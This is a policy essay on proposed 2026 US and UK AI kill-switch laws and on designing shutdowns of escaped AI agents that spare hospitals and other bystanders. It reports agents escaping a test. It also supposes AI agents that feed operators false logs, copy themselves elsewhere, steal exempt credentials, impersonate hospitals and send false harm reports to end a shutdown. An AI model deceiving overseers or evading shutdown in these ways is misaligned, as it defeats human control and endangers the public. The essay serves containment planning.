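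## Kill-switch laws and their protection of bystanders

In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws, usually called "kill-switch" laws, that would let officials order the shutdown of an AI system or a data centre. None of them is in force. They matter to bystanders because they would determine, before an emergency, who gets a warning, who can appeal and who pays for the losses.

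### Where the proposals stand

The most detailed American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the incident probably drew attention to the bill rather than inspiring it. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Feldgoise and colleagues, the Georgetown researchers who described narrow and blunt kill switches, also list a bill from Representative Tom Kean and Senate bill 5417 among the recent proposals.

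California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Under the recommendations that followed on 18 November, companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services, which should have some knowledge of how service failures affect people.

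California's recommendations have no legal force until lawmakers act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). A bill would have to define an emergency and decide what protection users get. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might leave a state's shutdown power intact but deny officials information they need to use it well. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

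The Labour MP Alex Sobel first put forward the British proposal in the House of Commons, as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a broader version, listed among the amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government rejected the idea in September. The Lords version is still worth comparing with the American bill because it would have let a minister close whole data centres and mentions compensation.

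| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment (Lords version) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage, hiding from a monitor, or loss of control | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk |
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
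| What can be stopped | A large company's AI system, or particular users' access to it | Data centres and widely used AI systems |
| Proportionality | Action must suit the nature and immediacy of the incident | No explicit test |
| Notice | Company tells users, as far as practicable | Minister tells the operator or AI provider, in some cases |
| Essential services | Officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules | No exemption |
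| Duration | No limit | No limit, and a review must come before reopening |
| Court review | Company has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court | Operator or AI provider can go to the High Court, in some cases |
| Compensation | None | High Court may order it |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to two years in prison for failing to meet the advance requirements |

### What could trigger an order

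The American bill would cover an AI system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach that much revenue. Ordinary businesses that use AI would have no duty to build a kill switch, but they could still lose the model they depend on.

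The list of four triggers is broad, and only one requires deaths or economic damage. Another covers an AI system that hides an action from a monitor, and a third covers interference with an instruction to shut down. The fourth, loss of control, includes pursuing any goal the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a customer-service agent that issues unrequested refunds. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown in such a case, but it leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgment.

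The bill is narrow in other ways. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and that one of the models was unreleased. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have disputed an order.

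Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the department had no other source, it might learn of an escape two weeks late and have to use a much blunter measure than it would have needed if the company had reported promptly.

The British amendment sets a higher bar for harm but doesn't require the AI to be out of control, so people misusing an obedient AI to attack computer systems could also trigger it. "Catastrophic risk" includes large-scale disruption to essential services, which closing a big data centre could also cause. The amendment doesn't require the minister to compare the harm from a closure with the harm it is meant to prevent.

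### What a hospital could expect

Suppose an agent built on a popular model is disabling a water company's computers, and a hospital uses the same model to read scans. Under the American bill, the Secretary could suspend one account or shut down the model for everybody. A complete shutdown might well be proportionate to an attack on a water supply, even if closing the account would have been enough. The bill requires the Secretary to consider whether the response suits the incident, but not how it would affect the hospital.

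The bill does deal with such users earlier, when officials write the rules on what companies must be able to do. Officials must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. They must also consider requiring companies to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the hospital to an earlier version could spare its patients much of the harm, and Anthropic already does something similar when an older model answers requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. But officials could consider these options and still leave them out of the rules, and the Secretary need not use them in an emergency.

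The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The agency's staff work to protect hospitals and utilities, so they may be more alert to these dangers than the Commerce Department officials who ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

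The company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them "as soon as practicable". For the hospital, that could mean after the scans had stopped loading. The company would then have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force throughout, so a week could pass before anyone ruled on a mistake. The hospital could not make this request itself. It would depend on the company, which might prefer not to appeal if it was trying to stay on good terms with the government.

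Even a successful shutdown could last indefinitely, because the bill sets no end date and does not require the Secretary to review the order once the danger has passed. It also does not compensate customers or say whether they can sue the company for their losses. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that most AI contracts let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. The hospital would therefore probably bear its own losses.

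The fines could make matters worse for bystanders. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for cutting off too many customers. If an order told the company to suspend a suspicious "use pattern", it would have good reason to suspend everyone whose use looked remotely similar, much as banks refuse lawful payments to charities. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so the same fine would deter it much less.

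A British hospital that rented space in a data centre could have lost its records if the minister closed the centre, even if the hospital didn't use AI. Before the centre could reopen, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one. The amendment makes no exception for tenants who had nothing to do with the emergency.

The amendment would require written notice and allow applications to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. But it seems to tie these rights to the minister's power to act against a suspected offence, such as failing to install shutdown equipment. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction might not have these rights under the amendment. The numbering is also confusing, because the part about notice refers to the subsection on prison sentences. Only operators and AI providers would be told of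 the right to apply, and it's unclear whether the court could compensate their tenants.

Another of Kidron's proposals in the same list would have let the communications regulator, Ofcom, designate a data centre of any size as essential because of who its customers are. It was meant to regulate security, but it would also have shown ministers which data centres were most dangerous to close, which could have helped bystanders indirectly.

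Both texts require a report to lawmakers after an order. The British minister would have had seven days to explain the decision to Parliament. The American report has no deadline and need not describe the effects on users. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from public-records laws, so researchers could struggle to find out how many people a shutdown had harmed.

### The case for quick, broad powers

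Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, including making financial transactions and controlling transport (Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). He wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for stopping a dangerous system. In August he said that advanced models were already hacking companies without authorisation, so the bill had to pass this year (Congressman Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports the bill as a way to keep humans in control (MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

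In Britain, Clement-Jones called the proposed powers a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the original amendment, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

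Bystanders also have an interest in a quick shutdown. Patients would suffer if an escaped AI attacked their hospital, and shutting down a model early could spare a city from losing a data centre or its power supply later. A company has commercial reasons to delay a shutdown, whereas officials can consider harm to people who are not its customers.

This argument is strongest if a company knows its system is dangerous and refuses to stop it. OpenAI's delay in the summer had a different cause. Its staff let a test continue in June because they did not understand what the agents were doing. A government with less information would probably not have understood either, so it would not have known to order a stop even if it had the legal power to do so.

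The US government can also force a withdrawal without a new law, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. This is partly an argument for the bill, because an order under it would require consultation between departments, notice to users and a report to Congress. Anthropic mentioned none of these in its account of the June order. But the bill would not stop the government from using export controls again, so bystanders would get these protections only if officials chose the new procedure.

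Neither proposal could reach every system. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies. A British minister could close data centres in Britain but not one in Virginia, and British users would have no say if Washington shut down a model they relied on. ITPro's article argues that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

### Who decides, what stops and when

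In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They also describe strong public pressure to act. After the summer's incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

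Their objection applies to some of the proposals more than others. The American bill is fairly clear about who decides and what can be shut off. It is less clear about when, because "loss of control" could cover a trivial mistake or a global emergency. The British amendment also names the person who decides, but it would let regulations authorise "any other action necessary" against an operator suspected of an offence. That could conceivably include cutting off the building's electricity, which could affect neighbours in ways Parliament had never debated.

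Feldgoise and colleagues group possible interventions by what would be shut off, in levels from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the developer.

The right combination of measures depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict access to it, or a network operator can block the criminal's internet address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, by companies that have never worked together. The researchers want officials to answer four questions before giving an order:

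1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will stop it?
3. Who controls that measure, and how can officials contact them?
4. How will officials check that it worked?

The American bill covers the last question well, because the company must confirm that it has carried out the order and the department must then verify this, by inspection if necessary. The bill covers the third question only when the owner is a large AI company, and it has no equivalent of the second. In the example of the water company, the second question would have led officials to try closing the account before they shut down the hospital's model. But asking it would not always protect bystanders. If only a complete shutdown could stop the attack, that would be the least disruptive measure that worked, however many people it hurt. Officials would still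 have to decide whether stopping the attack was worth that harm.

### When a power cut misses its target

In their Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Even the right official could not stop an AI if the order could not reach the machine.

In their scenario, an agent escapes from a mid-sized firm, and the developer that licensed the original model has no control over the agent or the hardware. The firm would probably earn too little for the American bill to cover it. The developer might be covered but would be unable to stop the agent. New rules might push developers to keep more control when they license models. Otherwise, authorities would have to turn to the data centre, its network or its electricity.

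Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions can act. They conclude that federal and state officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. They think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe threatening the whole country. The problem is therefore greatest with a moderately dangerous AI, when harm to bystanders is also hardest to justify.

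If investigators know which city the agent is in but not which building, they may cut power to several data centres and still miss it, putting every tenant in those buildings at risk for no benefit. The agent could deliberately cause this mistake by giving its owners false logs, as it does in the Brown scenario.

A power cut can harm bystanders more than the agent if the agent has better backup power. If a utility has to cut off a whole district, a dialysis clinic without a generator closes at once, while a data centre running the agent may have two days of fuel. If its network connection still works, the agent can use those two days to copy itself elsewhere. The clinic's patients would then have missed treatment even though the power cut did not slow the agent.

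A utility that doubts its legal authority to disconnect a customer may refuse, which keeps the neighbours' power on but gives the agent time. If the utility later complies, the agent may already have left. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, where a judge could order the data centre's operator to shut it down. This would also take time, but the operator can switch off its own generators, which a utility cannot, and the clinic would keep its electricity.

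## Designing a shutdown that spares civilians

The table compares the main cases. The blackout in Spain was an accident, but it is one of the few with an estimate of deaths.

| Case | Target | Service lost | Duration | Exemption | Who captured it | Known harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Government | Most trade and finance | Nearly 13 years | Oil-for-Food, with first deliveries in 1997 | Government, by about $1.8 billion | Epidemics and hunger; death toll disputed |
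| Al-Barakaat, 2001 | Suspected terrorist financing | Money transfers, telephones, internet | 9 months to 10 years | Individual licences | No evidence of capture | Money sent to Somalia fell by half |
| Afghanistan sanctions | Taliban | Foreign reserves, many bank payments | Since August 2021 | Broad licence after six months | Taliban, by at least $10.9 million | Delayed aid, shortage of cash |
| Tornado Cash | Money launderers | Lawful use of the program | 2 years and 7 months | Licences to withdraw money | No evidence of capture | Less privacy, money hard to withdraw lawfully |
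| Kashmir, 2019–20 | Militants | Internet, and at first mobile calls | 5½ months before any exemption | 301 websites and services | Unclear; some firms left out | Disrupted medical care; no death count |
| Afghan network, 2025 | "Immorality" | Internet and most telephones | 48 hours | None | Nobody | Failed calls, flights and payments |
| Russia, since 2025 | Drones | Mobile internet | Repeated cuts | More than 900 services | Probably large firms | Not measured |
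| Iran, 2026 | Cyberattackers, officially | Global internet | Almost three months from February | Selected people and professions | Officials and their allies | Online shops collapsed; no death count |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign users | Two AI models | 19 days | Some US organisations after two weeks | Unknown | Lost work; harm to patients not measured |
| Spain, 2025 | None | Electricity | About ten hours | Backup power | No evidence of capture | 147 or 167 excess deaths |

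These cases can't be ranked by harm because few have a death count. Spain has one because it records deaths daily. Iran's three-month shutdown may have killed more people without anyone being able to tell.

The people who abused an exemption usually had some control over it. Iraq's government chose its own suppliers, and Iran's security bodies decided who stayed online. But exemptions can also fail when officials are honest. Kashmir's officials approved the right banks but left out their login pages, and Afghans waited six months for a licence broad enough to cover ordinary business.

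### Where sanctions are a poor guide

Many sanctions are meant to make a target give in by worsening its position. A ruler may change policy because the army is unpaid or the public is angry, so a government that imposes an embargo can believe that civilian hardship helps. Civilian suffering doesn't make an escaped AI yield. Containment works by denying the AI computers, connections and power, so disconnecting a clinic that it cannot use doesn't help contain it. Containment is more like sanctions that limit what a target can do, such as an arms embargo.

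Civilian suffering could still influence officials' decisions. An AI trying to end a shutdown might attack hospitals or run on hospital computers to make officials hesitate to keep the network closed.

Exemptions are also riskier in a shutdown than under sanctions, because an AI agent can steal an exempt hospital's password and use its connection. An exemption that depends only on a name or an address is therefore weak. Exempting a narrow function, such as sending prescriptions to a particular pharmacy, would be safer, though even that could carry messages between copies of the AI.

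A charity can sometimes wait weeks for a sanctions licence, but a shutdown may last only hours, and a patient on a ventilator may not have even that long. Applications and appeals would usually come too late, so most of the protection has to be in place before the shutdown begins.

Civilians might be better off in a shutdown than under sanctions in one respect. Sanctions mostly hurt people who cannot vote in the country that imposes them, whereas a shutdown would hurt many of the government's own citizens, which could make ministers more careful. But foreign customers of an American cloud company would have no such influence on the US government.

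### Three tests from the law of war

The law of armed conflict has long limited attacks on targets near civilians. The rule of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to verify the target and choose methods that reduce civilian harm. These rules are a useful check on a shutdown order, although they don't govern switching off an AI in peacetime.

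Tilahun and Okafor, in *“Humanizing” Economic Sanctions?*, argue that war is in some respects better regulated than sanctions. Many sanctions are legally countermeasures, which a state may take against another state that has wronged it. The rules on countermeasures have no general ban on harming civilians. The official commentary gives only extreme examples of what the rules forbid, such as starvation.

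A countermeasure is supposed to be proportionate to the original injury, but in practice, according to Tilahun and Okafor, governments ask whether the sanctions are enough to change the target's behaviour. This "purpose test" permits any severity for as long as the target holds out. It also sets no time limit, so sanctions that begin with one violent election can last for years as their aims shift to wider reform.

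A shutdown order could have the same fault. If its purpose was to remove every copy of an AI, officials could keep a network closed until inspectors had checked every phone on it, even if the closure harmed patients.

Experts in the law of war increasingly accept that commanders must consider indirect and long-term harm before an attack and reassess it as a campaign continues. Governments seldom do this for sanctions. Tilahun and Okafor want them to assess harm both before imposing sanctions and while sanctions are in force, because elites can gradually shift the burden to poorer people. They cite high death estimates for Iraq that now look doubtful, but their argument doesn't depend on them.

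Experts on the law of war also say that commanders should not count on later aid to offset the harm they expect. By the same reasoning, a minister should not assume that an untested exemption will work. Tilahun and Okafor report that food prices in Iran rose by 186 per cent and health care prices by 125 per cent after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, even though the sanctions had humanitarian exemptions. Iran's own economic policies may have contributed to these increases.

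Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, propose a treaty based on these ideas. It would require automatic humanitarian exemptions, regular impact assessments and independent oversight. It would also protect power plants, ports and a country's basic economic functions, and stop governments from using internet cables or global payment systems as economic weapons. Without an exception for emergencies, a similar rule for AI could forbid closing a network even to stop a catastrophe. Millar and Tilahun concede that their treaty is unlikely to be adopted soon and suggest starting with a voluntary code.

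Other lawyers doubt that the law of war is the right model. Tilahun and Okafor discuss three of them:

- Amichai Cohen thinks a strict rule of distinction would outlaw nearly all sanctions except highly targeted ones, and that nobody can calculate their exact harms and gains. A strict rule would also prevent most shutdowns of shared networks.
- Mary Ellen O'Connell warns that borrowing the rules of war means borrowing their exceptions. Those rules accept that some civilians will die, whereas a peacetime government should start from a stricter position.
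- Matthew Craven fears that refining the rules makes sanctions seem normal, so people stop asking whether to use them at all.

O'Connell's objection seems the most serious for a shutdown. A government that considered harm to patients an acceptable result of an attack might not look hard enough for a way to keep their hospital connected. So the tests are better treated as minimum requirements than as permission.

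AI law has barely begun to address these questions. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when service could resume. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighed the harm a stop could cause.

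A fairly small power cut could do as much damage as the AI incident that triggered it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, or $1,000 a person. If smaller blackouts cost the same per person, cutting power to 100,000 people for a week would do $100 million of damage, which is enough to count as an AI incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

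### When exemptions save more lives

Proportionality requires a comparison of harms, and a simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Counting only deaths, a measure is worth taking when:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, q is the chance that the measure works if the alarm is true, L is the number of deaths the AI threatens, and C is the number of deaths the measure causes whether or not the alarm is true.

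Suppose officials can either cut a region's network completely or keep some essential services connected. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance that the alarm is true is 0.5.

| | Full cut | Cut with exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working (q) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Deaths caused (C) | 2,000 | 300 |
| Net lives saved if the AI threatens 10,000 | 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 | 2,500 − 300 = 2,200 |
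| Net lives saved if the AI threatens 1,000,000 | 300,000 − 2,000 = 298,000 | 250,000 − 300 = 249,700 |

With 10,000 lives at risk, the cut with exemptions is better even though it is less likely to work. It stays better as long as its chance of working is above 0.26, the point at which both options save a net 1,000 lives. So the exemptions could help the AI a good deal and still be worthwhile.

If the AI threatens a million lives, the full cut is better because its extra chance of stopping the AI outweighs the 1,700 additional deaths. The two options are equally good if the AI threatens 34,000 lives.

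Exemptions also let officials act on weaker evidence, which matters because early evidence is often poor. With 10,000 lives at risk, the full cut is worth making only if the chance that the alarm is true is above one in three, but with exemptions a six per cent chance is enough. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

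The calculation is easy to abuse because a frightening enough scenario can justify almost anything, a fault it shares with the purpose test. If an official imagines an AI that could kill a billion people, the calculation favors the full cut by about 98,000 lives even if the alarm has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. Officials should have to give evidence for the size of the threat and for the claim that a full cut would work better.

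That last claim needs checking, because the full cut's whole advantage comes from the difference between 0.6 and 0.5, and nobody has measured that difference for a real network. If the AI has already spread to thousands of home computers, both numbers may be close to zero. At 0.1, the full cut would save an expected 500 of the 10,000 people at risk and kill 2,000.

### Seven rules and what they cost

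The earlier cases suggest seven rules for designing a shutdown. The table separates those with direct support from those that rest mainly on inference. Nobody has tested any of them while containing an escaped AI.

| Rule | Basis | Main cost to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Map dependencies beforehand | Partly evidence: hidden dependencies caused harm, but the benefit of maps is inferred | An AI could use a stolen map |
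| Separate AI computing from essential services | Inferred from harm to tenants of shared data centres | Little, but it costs money and may create false confidence |
| Write standing exemptions | Evidence: delay harmed people under sanctions | An AI may use an exempt connection |
| Protect those who rely on exemptions | Inferred from why banks refuse lawful payments | Companies may check connections less carefully |
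| Let an independent body choose and audit exemptions | Partly evidence: insiders captured exemptions, and independent review removed names from a list | Delay, if the body must approve each decision |
| Set expiry dates | Inferred from restrictions that lasted too long | An AI may wait for the order to lapse |
| Count harm during the measure | Partly evidence: deaths can rise after a quiet first day | It takes staff and some working communications |

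Mapping, separation and counting would hardly reduce the chance of stopping the AI, so they are worth doing even when a million lives are at risk. Exemptions and expiry dates could reduce that chance, so officials might have to narrow or suspend them in an extreme emergency.

### What to map and test beforehand

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two ways in which several services can fail. In a common-mode failure, they share a weakness, as when an ambulance dispatcher and a pharmacy rent servers in the same building. In the other, one failure causes the next. For example, closing a payment network could stop fuel deliveries, and a hospital's generator might run out of fuel two days later. The officials in RAND's exercise fell back on a list of critical sectors, which would not reveal either problem.

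A useful map would record which systems each service needs, who controls them, how long the service can run without them and what it can use instead. It would also show where officials could stop an agent. Perez identifies six such places: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the computer chips and the power supply. A different company may control each one.

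Who loses service depends on which servers are shut down. Shutting down the server that runs the agent's program leaves the model available to everyone else, but someone, or the agent itself, could restart the program elsewhere. Shutting down the model's servers cuts off every customer who relies on them, and the program may keep carrying out instructions it has already received.

Sanctions officials could use similar maps. Millar and Tilahun propose charting each target's ownership, its links to decision-makers and the share of its business that serves civilians, and updating the chart at least once a year. Such a map would have shown that Al-Barakaat ran much of Somalia's telephone service. Yearly updates would be too slow for cloud computing, where a hospital can move its records to another provider in a few days.

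The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends one coordinating authority for the water, power and data systems on which data centres depend. This authority could maintain the map, but it would need information that cloud companies usually treat as confidential.

Officials also need drills in which people try to call an ambulance or order insulin with the main network off. Mapping alone would not have saved the Optus callers, whose phones often failed to switch to other networks within range. Officials should keep the map on paper or on isolated computers, because an AI that read it would learn which connections they were least willing to cut.

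### Where to put AI data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend building large AI data centres in remote places, which they compare to placing nuclear missile silos away from cities. They are mainly concerned with rival states that might sabotage or bomb each other's AI projects. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run ordinary consumer services, so that an attacker would have less reason to disable both.

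Building data centres far from where people live would also help if officials had to cut a district's power during a containment operation, because fewer people would lose electricity. It would not help a hospital 500 kilometres away that kept its records in the data centre. Separating advanced AI models from other customers' systems matters more than location, because a site that runs only those models could close without interrupting access to medical records or card payments.

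At remote sites, a small regional grid might cope badly if several huge data centres disconnected at once, as 60 did in Virginia in 2024. Planners would need to check whether the grid could handle this before approving a cluster of them.

Separation should make containment easier. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centres. But an escaped agent could leave the buildings meant for it and rent space among ordinary businesses, and officials who trusted the separation might look in the wrong place.

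Hospitals and utilities also use AI, so complete separation is impossible. A hospital could keep a smaller, older model on its own machines for urgent work, such as sorting scans, but it would pay every year for a backup it might never need.

Software can provide some separation inside a shared building. *Beyond Training (2026)* describes off-switch procedures that suspend a single customer without closing the whole platform, and reports that four companies offered parts of such a system. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* suggests narrowing an agent's authority, on terms the parties agreed beforehand, when stopping it completely would cause significant loss. A clinic's scheduling agent, for example, might still be allowed to read appointments but not change them. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the controls.

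### Exemptions that people can use at once

A standing exemption could spare people the long waits seen in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it should cover every service a task depends on. If a hospital is allowed to order insulin, the exemption must include the login page, the supplier's stock system, the payment and the driver's telephone. Otherwise the exemption could fail, as it did for banking sites in Kashmir.

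Network operators could make the connection less useful to an AI by limiting it to short messages between known parties. They would also need to confirm who was asking for access. Perez warns that someone could impersonate an official and order a false shutdown, and an AI could similarly impersonate a hospital and ask to be reconnected.

Services that can run without a connection don't need an exemption. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. They would also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. This protects people without leaving the AI a way out, so it should come before exempting more connections.

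Companies also need a reason to honour the exemptions. Millar and Tilahun recommend that American regulators promise banks they will not penalise them for handling lawful humanitarian payments, and publish a handbook of examples. They think this could substantially reduce overcompliance without a new law. That is probably optimistic, since few of the American non-profits surveyed in 2025 had noticed any improvement from earlier licences and guidance.

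A shutdown law could protect companies from punishment if they keep a listed hospital connected in good faith, and fine them if they disconnect it without cause. But a company that cannot be punished for a mistake may check suspicious traffic less carefully. The law could limit this risk by protecting companies only for listed connections and requiring them to report anything unusual on those connections.

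### Who should choose the exemptions

The officials who order a shutdown should not also decide which services stay online, because they might exempt those run by their friends. An independent body could choose the exempt services in advance, using published criteria such as how soon people would die without them and whether a backup exists. Popularity, which guides Russia's list of exempt services, would be a worse criterion. The body could publish the kinds of service it had approved while keeping their technical addresses secret.

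Independent oversight is harder to arrange during the emergency, because a committee that had to approve every connection could become as slow as the one that examined contracts for Iraq. It would be better for the independent body to approve the list of exemptions beforehand, let operators make urgent additions, and audit those additions within days. The audit should record who asked for each exemption, who received it and whom the operators refused.

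The UN removed Al-Barakaat from its list after the Ombudsperson's report, which suggests that independent review can change decisions. Millar and Tilahun want impact assessments to be independent of the offices that run sanctions, because those offices may defend their own programmes. But large hospital groups or technology firms can still put pressure on an independent body.

### When a shutdown order should end

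Perez proposes that an emergency order limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also set in advance the conditions for resuming service and name who can certify that they have been met. People affected could get the order reviewed promptly.

Setting an expiry date on a shutdown order conflicts with Gruetzemacher's argument for keeping a measure in place until the threat is gone, since an AI's hidden copies could wait for the order to expire.

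The calculation suggests that officials should review a shutdown order as evidence arrives. Suppose they have cut the network completely. After three days, investigators have found nothing and lower their estimate of the chance that the alarm is true from 0.5 to 0.1. If 1,000 of the 2,000 expected deaths are still to come, continuing the shutdown would save an expected 600 lives (0.1 × 0.6 × 10,000) but lead to 1,000 expected deaths. Officials should then end or narrow the order. If investigators had found hidden copies of the AI instead, the case for renewing the order would be stronger than the original case for issuing it.

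A shutdown order should end only when officials decide to end it, and service should return in stages, starting with connections that inspectors have checked. Officials also need a way to meet when ordinary communications are down. Without these safeguards, an order could lapse and release the AI because nobody could reach the judge.

Extra procedures can also cause delay, which has often been the larger problem with AI so far. Perez studied 1,213 harmful AI incidents classified by two language models and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes, fraud and the like, so they are weak evidence about escaped agents. They are still a reason to apply the strictest checks when a shutdown is renewed, after officials have had time to gather evidence, rather than in the first few hours.

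### Counting harm while it can still be reduced

Millar and Tilahun recommend humanitarian assessments at least once a year for broad sanctions, with thresholds at which officials must review the programme. In a shutdown, the assessments would have to happen every few hours. The thresholds might include the number of failed emergency calls, the hours of generator fuel left at hospitals and the days of insulin left at pharmacies.

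Officials should watch shortages more closely than deaths, which in Spain rose only after the first day. Shortages also show what to restore. If several dialysis clinics had less than a day of power left, for example, the utility could reconnect their streets or send generators before anyone missed treatment.

Collecting this information requires staff and communications when both are scarce. Officials could divide the area beforehand among nurses, pharmacists and local emergency workers, who would report by radio or in person. Perez points out that cutting power can destroy logs, so officials should also record what each operator disconnected and store that record somewhere safe.

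An AI trying to get back online could inflate the count of civilian harm by sending false reports of dying patients. But if officials ignored every report they could not verify, they might miss a real emergency. A local inspector who can check the hospital ward in person would be more useful than another message over the same network.
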